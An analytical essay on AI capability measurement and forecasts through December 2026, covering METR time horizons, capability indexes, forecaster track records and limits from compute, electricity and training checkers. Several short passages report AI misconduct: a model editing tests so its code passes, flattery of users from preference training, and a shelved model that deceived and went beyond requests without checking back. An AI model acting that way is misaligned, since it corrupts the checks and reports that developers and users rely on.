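SWE-bench, the set of real programming problems of which o3 solved about 72%, counts a problem as solved if the new code passes a set of tests. Human maintainers rejected half of the passing code changes they reviewed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The rejected changes were often poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 80% of the problems would produce acceptable changes for only 40%. Maintainers send back human work too, and an agent could probably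 fix many of the faults once someone pointed them out, but the tests still overstate how much work the agent can finish without help.

For its GDPval test, released in September 2025, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. Other experts in the same field then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

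The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations, architectural designs and small video games. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and at launch the best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects.

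These scores are about a year old or more, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026. The contrast is still informative because the first results came from models of the same generation. GDPval supplies the necessary files and a precise request for something like a report or spreadsheet. A Remote Labor Index project may require many files that have to work together, often in formats where an agent's weak vision is a handicap. A flaw that would slightly lower a report's score can make an animation unusable. In the more recent test at Epoch AI, Hong also judged whether the work was good enough to use, and found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for an employee.

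### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its measurements, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months. That would be a tenfold increase each year. The one-week figure is second-hand and best treated as a rough estimate.

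Progress on tasks that require judgement was less impressive. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' job, and had those researchers score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can narrowly meet METR's standard without being one its staff would want to run. On another task, grading philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

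The improvement within a year makes it hard to argue that models will never learn judgement. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two graders may disagree about a design, and there is no natural scale for saying one design is twice as good as another.

### What happens inside the companies

The companies' employees give agents work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

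OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. These results are consistent with the September announcement, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours.

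In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the horizon chart is badly misleading. Naam estimates that the best model on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam uses an estimate for each company's own model instead of the best model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

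The larger ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a capability index, not from a METR measurement. In February, METR measured an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Opus 4.6. At the trend since 2023, that would have grown to about three and a half hours by September, roughly 17 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The results at 50% suggest a similar ratio. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon at OpenAI is perhaps two or three hours, and the horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is 13 to 20 times as long. These are crude calculations from different models and dates, but even these smaller ratios would mean a very large gap.

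Some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that employees sometimes ask for things that are impossible. If one request in five fails because a file is missing or the idea could never have worked, an agent cannot have an 80% horizon of any length, however capable it is. Researchers also know their own projects well, so if OpenAI measures tasks by how long they take its own researchers, a three-hour task there might take one of METR's newcomers considerably longer. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

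An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a batch of three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the 54% that fail. The average task then takes the researcher about 2.1 hours instead of three, a saving of 29%. At that failure rate, using the agent saves time only if checking takes less than about 83 minutes per task. A researcher can quickly confirm that a program runs faster, but finding a subtle error in an experiment may take nearly as long as running it again.

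## Has progress sped up, and did forecasters expect it?

METR's time horizon mostly tracks programming work. Judging whether AI in general is improving faster than it used to requires a measure that covers more subjects and stays useful for years. Few individual tests do both, because models tend to go from failing almost everything on a test to passing almost everything within a few years, after which the test can no longer distinguish between them.

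### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining tests of different difficulty, 41 of them according to Epoch AI. The idea resembles chess ratings, except that each benchmark gets a rating as well as each model. Psychologists use the same mathematics, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is:

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

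Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
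|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so a dramatic rise on a benchmark like ARC-AGI may reflect a fairly small gain in ability.

Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty and slope, choosing the values that together best explain all the scores. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not build in a speed-up.

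The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its result. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 165 is not "10% better" than 150, just as 22 °C is not 10% hotter than 20 °C.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests and models link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with ECI scores.

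### Which curve predicts best?

Epoch AI first looked for a speed-up by fitting two connected lines to past data. The best ECI score had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. But a line with a bend almost always fits past data better than a straight one because it is more flexible, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares curves by how well they predict later data.

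The study fits eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. The simplest curve is a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest, and a third is a line that can bend once. The other five steepen gradually, and the most extreme of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

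For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It also tested whether dropping any single model changed which curve was best, and ran a version in which a burst of small releases could not be mistaken for faster progress.

Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But on any one metric, some of the steepening curves fit about as well. It is therefore unclear whether progress will be fast but steady from here, as the pair of lines implies, or keep getting faster, as a hyperbola implies.

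Attributing the acceleration to "reasoning" may also be an overstatement. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. The earlier estimate also placed the acceleration in the ECI five months before OpenAI presented o1. Perhaps something else was already improving, or perhaps the date is imprecise. The older scores are certainly imprecise, with an interval of 115 to 133 for the original GPT-4, compared with 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro.

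A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

All three metrics that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reasoning training works best, so they may overstate how much faster AI has improved at other work. Nobody has a comparable record going back to 2023 for work such as research planning or legal strategy. METR's weaker results on judgement in November 2026 are consistent with this concern, but they cover too short a period to show whether progress on judgement has sped up.

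### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nine days before Epoch AI published its study. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic fitted two connected lines to the AECI scores of its record-setting models. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the point where the lines met.

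With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the index rose by 15.5 points per year before the bend and 28.8 per year after. Moving the bend one model later, to Opus 4.6, barely changed the first rate but raised the second to 67.4. The second line then covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model could make it much steeper.

The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its level precisely. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but it did not disclose the details.

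Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed within days, landed close to the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds a fluke and an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for the jump. Todd also considers newly learned general skills for long tasks and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't increase model size that much every two months.

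Todd also reports an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. A reader pointed out that this estimate only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it isn't independent evidence. The index's trend includes OpenAI's and Google's models, and Anthropic had been behind it, so a model well above Anthropic's own trend could still be close to the industry's.

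Later data suggests that progress at Anthropic did speed up, though by an amount nearer the bottom of the original range. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### A scale without equal units

All these comparisons assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units like this, as a thermometer does with degrees. Without them, whether a trend is straight or bent may depend on the scale chosen for the index.

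The ECI's units come from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves from 27% to 50% gains one unit, and a model that improves from 50% to 88% gains two. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well but would space the models differently, so the scores alone don't determine the spacing. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, whether it consists of chess puzzles or science questions.

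The time horizon is measured in hours, but Lewis finds that it behaves like a transformed test score. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% of the total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in hours. Treating the hours as amounts of capability gives absurd results. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so that upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

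Lewis then suggests that the 2024 speed-up could instead reflect a change in the tests. If a test becomes more sensitive just as reasoning models arrive, steady progress can look like acceleration. Around that time, researchers released many new reasoning benchmarks, which separate models more sharply than older ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's tasks have a similar break between very short software actions and longer tasks. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, is the only metric that shows no speed-up.

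This would mean that the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, since both could contain the same distortion. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, because the benchmarks could have become sharper while progress also sped up. It is difficult to settle this by running the old models on the new tests, because they fail nearly everything there, which is why people needed the old tests.

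The objection leaves the ranking of models largely unchanged. If one model beats another on most benchmarks, it is very probably better at that kind of work, whatever the units. Claims limited to what was measured also hold. For example, the length of METR's tasks that models complete has been doubling faster than it did before 2024. But this doesn't establish that "AI is becoming capable twice as fast", or whether one upgrade was a bigger leap in intelligence than another. The ratio of 4.3 shows little more than that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model so far and scored higher than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted.

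Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative, because dollars are at least a consistent unit. These measures also suggest that progress has sped up. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, making up a larger share of the total, so it doesn't prove that the technology itself sped up.

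### What forecasters said, and what happened

A forecast that gives a number and a date can be proved wrong even if people disagree about how to measure progress, but many of the best-known forecasts give neither. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling alone would not produce general intelligence. In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would disappoint. Todd notes the irony that talk of a wall was common in 2024, just when Epoch AI's faster trend began.

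People who expect scaling to produce human-level AI have left a longer record of forecasts. Cotra's Biological Anchors report, from the early 2020s, centred its forecast for human-level AI on the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers implausible. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described one company beginning to pull ahead of its rivals in late 2025 and AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) judges that AI is speeding up research several months earlier than in that scenario.

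The table compares these and other forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What happened | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Biological Anchors | early 2020s | Human-level AI most likely around the 2050s | Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s | Probably too slow |
| Marcus | March 2022 | Scaling alone is reaching its limits | GPT-4 a year later, then reasoning models; unreliability persisted | Too slow |
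| Lovely | June 2024 | The next generation will disappoint | GPT-5 scored 24 ECI points above GPT-4, yet did disappoint many people | Too slow on ability |
| Nesov | around the end of 2024 | Pretraining grows until about 2028, with runs of up to 5 × 10^27 operations in 2026 and 5 × 10^28 in 2027–28 | Pretraining loss fell quickly again; most 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 | Right direction; size perhaps too fast |
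| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI takes over AI research in 2027; one company pulls ahead | Research speed-up ahead of schedule; OpenAI and Anthropic still close | Too slow on the first, too fast on the second |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Reasoning compute soon stops growing at its early pace, and progress may slow | Compute growth must have slowed, at least at Anthropic; progress did not | Too slow on results |
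| Ord | October 2025 | More compute will help less than before | Better methods and pretraining kept progress fast | Too slow, though undated |
| Cotra | 14 January 2026 | A record horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About one working week, reported in November | Too slow |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | The same report | Probably too fast |
| A LessWrong post | early 2026 | Horizon growth starts to slow in 2026 and is back to doubling every seven months in 2027 | Doubling every 3.6 months, reported in November | Too slow so far |

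The forecasts from Epoch AI, Ord and the LessWrong post all rested on the argument that developers would use up the easy early gains from reasoning training. That was probably right, but progress also had other sources, so the argument turned out to be a poor guide to results.

Cotra's January forecast failed for a different reason, which was the choice of how much of the past trend to extend. The record horizon was then about five hours. Extending the average pace since 2019 gave 16 hours by the end of 2026, while the pace since 2024 gave 43 and the pace of 2025 alone gave 54. Cotra chose 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, and Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours by February. The figure reported in November was a working week, which is about 40 hours if taken literally and so close to the 43 hours from the pace since 2024. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the match may be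 partly luck.

In January Cotra also forecast that the best ECI score would reach 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 166, and two stronger models have come out since. Progress on that index has been roughly as expected in 2026, while progress on the time horizon was surprising within weeks.

Other close observers also underestimated progress, as Cotra's first forecast did. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than expected, and that Opus 4.6 was then better than expected again. Even a good forecaster will underestimate some models, but several underestimates in a row suggest a bias toward forecasting too low.

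Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks, although much too low on revenue. After Mythos Preview, one writer calculated that if the time horizon doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours, then by the end of 2026 agents would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years. The writer did not think this likely, and it didn't happen, but the calculation shows how much a single jump can change an extrapolation.

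Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, his median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, well after the events of *AI 2027*. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date to mid-2028, partly because of new models and METR's revised task set. Forecasts based on METR's time horizon are uncertain partly because the measurement itself is uncertain.

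I would be wary, as the forecasters usually are, of drawing a general rule from ten cases, because these are well-known forecasts rather than a random sample, and many of the forecasters read and influence each other. Still, most of the errors about test results since 2024 have been underestimates of progress, and extending the last year or two of the trend would have been more accurate than most of the arguments for an imminent slowdown.

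A shortage of computing power could still cause such a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute and the time horizon have both grown exponentially since 2019, and that compute growth may slow before 2030. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better methods, so lower spending would eventually slow both compute growth and that discovery. Spending has not slowed, so nothing in 2026 tests that forecast.

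## What could the next model built the same way achieve?

The simplest way to forecast what the next model could achieve is to extend a trend that past models have followed. This assumes that developers will keep training larger models, adding reasoning training and improving their methods at about the same rate as before. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend, its steepness, and where today's models stand on it.

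### A test on the past

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the model could complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours, measured on the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 356 days later. If the time horizon starts at h0 and doubles every D days, then after t days it is:

h = h0 × 2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of seven months (213 days), the horizon doubles 1.67 times and reaches about 6 hours. With a doubling time of 130 days, it doubles 2.74 times and reaches about 13 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast from the slower rate was therefore too low by a factor of at least 2.5, while the forecast from the faster rate was reasonably close.

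But METR calculated the faster rate in January 2026, partly from models released after o3, so it already reflected much of the year it was supposed to predict. Someone using METR's published seven-month trend in April 2025 would have forecast 6 hours. A fairer test of the faster rate starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The faster rate predicts about 11 hours four and a half months later, which is again too low but within METR's wide interval.

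The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was a better predictor over a similar period. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend predicts a score of 168 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. This is not a clean test either, because Epoch AI may have used some of the same models to estimate the trend.

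Extrapolating the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss would have badly underestimated how far it fell. At the rate that held until early 2026, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 between February and November, but it fell by about 0.12. A developer can predict loss better than any other measure for a planned training run, but outsiders don't know when the developer will manage to carry out that run.

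### Three projections for December 2027

The table extends each measure by one year, at a slow, a middle and a fast rate.

| Measure | Now | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 40 hours | 130 hours | 280 hours | 400 hours |
| ECI | 166 | 173 | 183 | 195 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | about 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The three columns forecast the time horizon using doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months. They start from the second-hand report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks lasting about a working week. If that length is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the forecast runs from about 65 to 800 hours, or from less than two working weeks to five months. METR would need many more very long tasks to confirm any number in that range.

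The middle figure for the ECI uses Epoch AI's trend. The slow figure assumes that base models stop improving and all gains come from later training and longer thinking. Ivanov estimated how fast scores would then rise, using 19 reasoning models with freely downloadable weights. A formula using only the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores, and at a fixed loss the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. Nobody knows whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

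The fast figure uses the growth rate of Anthropic's own index, which is about 29 points a year according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). The two indexes have different scales, so 195 is only a rough upper figure. It is also unclear which rate to extend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic scaled up reasoning training later. If so, another doubling is not due, but Anthropic now leads and is progressing faster than OpenAI did, so progress over the next year could still exceed the middle figure.

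For loss, the slow and fast figures use the rates METR found before and after February 2026. The middle figure uses the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.06 a year. The starting point is the loss at which, according to OpenAI, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

### What these numbers would mean for work

An agent with a 50% horizon of 280 hours would complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer seven weeks. That would be remarkable, but it would not mean that employers could leave the agent to do seven weeks of work unsupervised. Someone who already knows the project might finish such a task in less than two weeks.

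The tasks that an agent completes reliably would also be much shorter. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, today's 80% horizon is around 4 hours, and it would reach 13 to 40 hours by December 2027. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it has too few suitable tasks to measure them accurately.

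The projection is much lower if it starts from real work at OpenAI. Naam's figures imply that the company's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on research tasks. Multiplying that by the same factor of 3.3 to 10 gives 40 minutes to two hours. Even this may be too high, since Naam finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But four months is a short period, and employees may have given agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more.

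On a benchmark where the best model now scores 50%, a gain of 17 points on the ECI would raise the score to about 79% if the benchmark has the gentle slope of WeirdML, and to 97% if it has the steep slope of ARC-AGI. Most of today's tests would therefore barely distinguish the leading models. An employer couldn't tell from this gain whether the model can do a particular job. The two models that top the index today still fell short of the employee standard in Hong's trial, and nobody has worked out what score would be enough.

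### The window from 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the most concrete forecast based on loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

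Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 47% to just under 50%. That change doesn't show what else the model would be able to do. The forecast relies on the fact that earlier falls in loss came with new abilities, most recently in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Lorica reports a somewhat more specific expectation that AI could contribute to a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027.

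OpenAI's next internal model is probably closer to this window than any model OpenAI has released. Don't Worry About the Vase describes a huge improvement in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. Pachocki wrote about the window as still to come, so the internal model had presumably not reached it by 22 November.

Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would enter the window in about May 2027 at the fast rate, at the end of 2027 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and in the second half of 2029 at the slow rate. If gw is right that the company spent 2026 catching up after two years of failed attempts, the fast rate should not last, and the end of 2027 seems a better guess than May.

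The scaling law gives another estimate, but it depends on the floor for this kind of code, which outsiders don't know. With an exponent of 0.15, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.5 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and nearly 6 times if it is 0.5. Either would be possible within a year if effective compute grew 24-fold, as it would under the assumptions used earlier. But if the floor were 0.7, no amount of compute would take a model below it.

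The window also applies only to OpenAI's measurements. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. An Anthropic model with a loss of 0.70 could therefore be less capable than an OpenAI model with the same loss.

Even for OpenAI, a rapid fall in loss may not bring an equally rapid rise in ability. The ECI and METR's index, the MCI, show no break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A base model could become much better at predicting the next token without getting as much extra benefit from a long chain of thought. METR reviewed the note proposing this less thoroughly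 than its usual reports.

### Chips, electricity and money

A rough calculation shows what larger training runs require. Suppose that a modern AI chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second and that training uses a quarter of this. Suppose also that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts and costs $3 an hour to rent. These are round numbers for illustration, and they give the following requirements for a 90-day run:

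| Training compute (operations) | Chips | Power | Electricity used | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 26,000 | 50 megawatts | 0.1 terawatt-hours | $170 million |
| 10^27 | 260,000 | 500 megawatts | 1.1 terawatt-hours | $1.7 billion |
| 10^28 | 2.6 million | 5 gigawatts | 11 terawatt-hours | $17 billion |

A training run of 10^27 operations would occupy about half of a one-gigawatt campus for three months. AI companies expected to complete campuses of that size in 2026. The run would cost a tiny fraction of the nearly $1 trillion that companies invest in AI each year. A company with such a campus could therefore train a successor on that scale in 2027 if it thought the result was worth it. It would have to take the chips away from customers and experiments, which may matter more than the money.

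Electricity becomes a serious limit at the scale of the last row. A company that started at 10^27 and quadrupled its training compute every year would reach 10^28 in about 20 months and then need five such campuses for one run, or somewhat fewer with more efficient chips. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is growth of roughly 16% a year. Delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold back faster growth, and the agency expects some planned projects never to go ahead.

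Training compute can grow faster than electricity use for a while because chips improve and a company can devote a larger share of them to one run, but this cannot continue for many years. These limits could matter a great deal for models in 2028 and 2029, but they seem unlikely to stop the next model.

### Problems, checkers and time

Reasoning training may run into limits sooner, because it depends on a supply of suitable problems and reliable checkers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. One stage of Qwen's training used fewer than 4,000 problems, but finding them took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. Each problem had to be new to the model and as hard as possible without being beyond it, and the set had to cover many subjects. AI companies also hire people with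 doctorates to write such problems.

A checker that works for one model may fail for its successor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. Patel and AJ note that designers often discover such loopholes only after a model has used them. Anthropic reduced this behavior in Claude 4 with better training environments and monitoring, but GPT-5.6 Sol's record on METR's tasks shows that the problem persisted in 2026.

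Developers can partly replace exact checkers with another model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write such criteria for medical questions. A stronger model should be a better grader, so developers can grade more answers this way as models improve. But the model being trained may learn to please the grader. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's flattery of users partly to training on user preferences.

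Long tasks also make each round of training take longer. An agent that works four times as fast as a person needs 10 hours for a 40-hour task. A developer can run hundreds of attempts at the same time, but the model can learn from an attempt only after it ends. A thousand rounds would take nearly 14 months, compared with one week if each attempt lasted ten minutes. More chips would not help much. To reduce the delay, developers can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, or train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones. Given how quickly horizons have grown, at least one of these approaches must work fairly well.

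Time limits pretraining too. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and reasoning training and safety tests follow. To release a model in December 2027, a developer would probably have to start pretraining by that summer, so discoveries made after that could improve only the later stages. This is a reason to expect checkers and time, rather than money or electricity, to limit the next model.

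AI systems could shorten the time that AI research takes, which none of the three projections includes as a separate cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human research teams will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the assessment justifies expecting a break from the trend.

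### Models that stay in the laboratory

The public usually cannot use the strongest model in existence. Developers need time to test a new model, and they may lack the chips to offer a large one at a price customers will pay. They can also use an unreleased model themselves, for research or to write training data for a smaller model.

The gap between unreleased and public models can be small. METR's chart of Anthropic's index includes several unreleased models, and dprkay notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of them. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same pretrained model, so they show little about how far ahead a new one might be. OpenAI's unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and its unreleased model in November had a lower loss than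 GPT-6.2.

A company can also decide that a finished model is unsafe to sell. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI had called the model state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and several other areas. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

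These faults matter most in the kind of work the model was supposed to do better. An agent that rarely stops to ask will finish more long tasks, but it will also do more damage when it misunderstands one. Training that rewards only the finished result could easily strengthen both tendencies. If so, a longer time horizon may come with more reasons not to release the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed public access to a stronger model by only weeks. Even so, it complicates dated forecasts, because a prediction about what AI can do in December 2027 could be true of models inside the laboratories but not of the products on sale. Public measurements add another delay, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model on its tasks. When METR last updated its list, it had published no time horizon for some important models, such as GPT-5.5.

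### Abilities that the lines do not cover

A trend line can only be used to predict performance on the kind of tests it is based on. A longer time horizon on METR's self-contained tasks does not show whether an agent could learn a job over several months. After half a year, a good employee knows which customers complain, which parts of the software break and whose advice is unreliable. A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, but it can write notes and read them later. Results from the ARC games show how much a good note-taking system can help, though those games are short and have clear rules.

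Better memory might be enough for many jobs. Developers could also find a way to update a model's weights safely from its daily work. That would arguably be a new technique, and no existing trend shows when they might find it.

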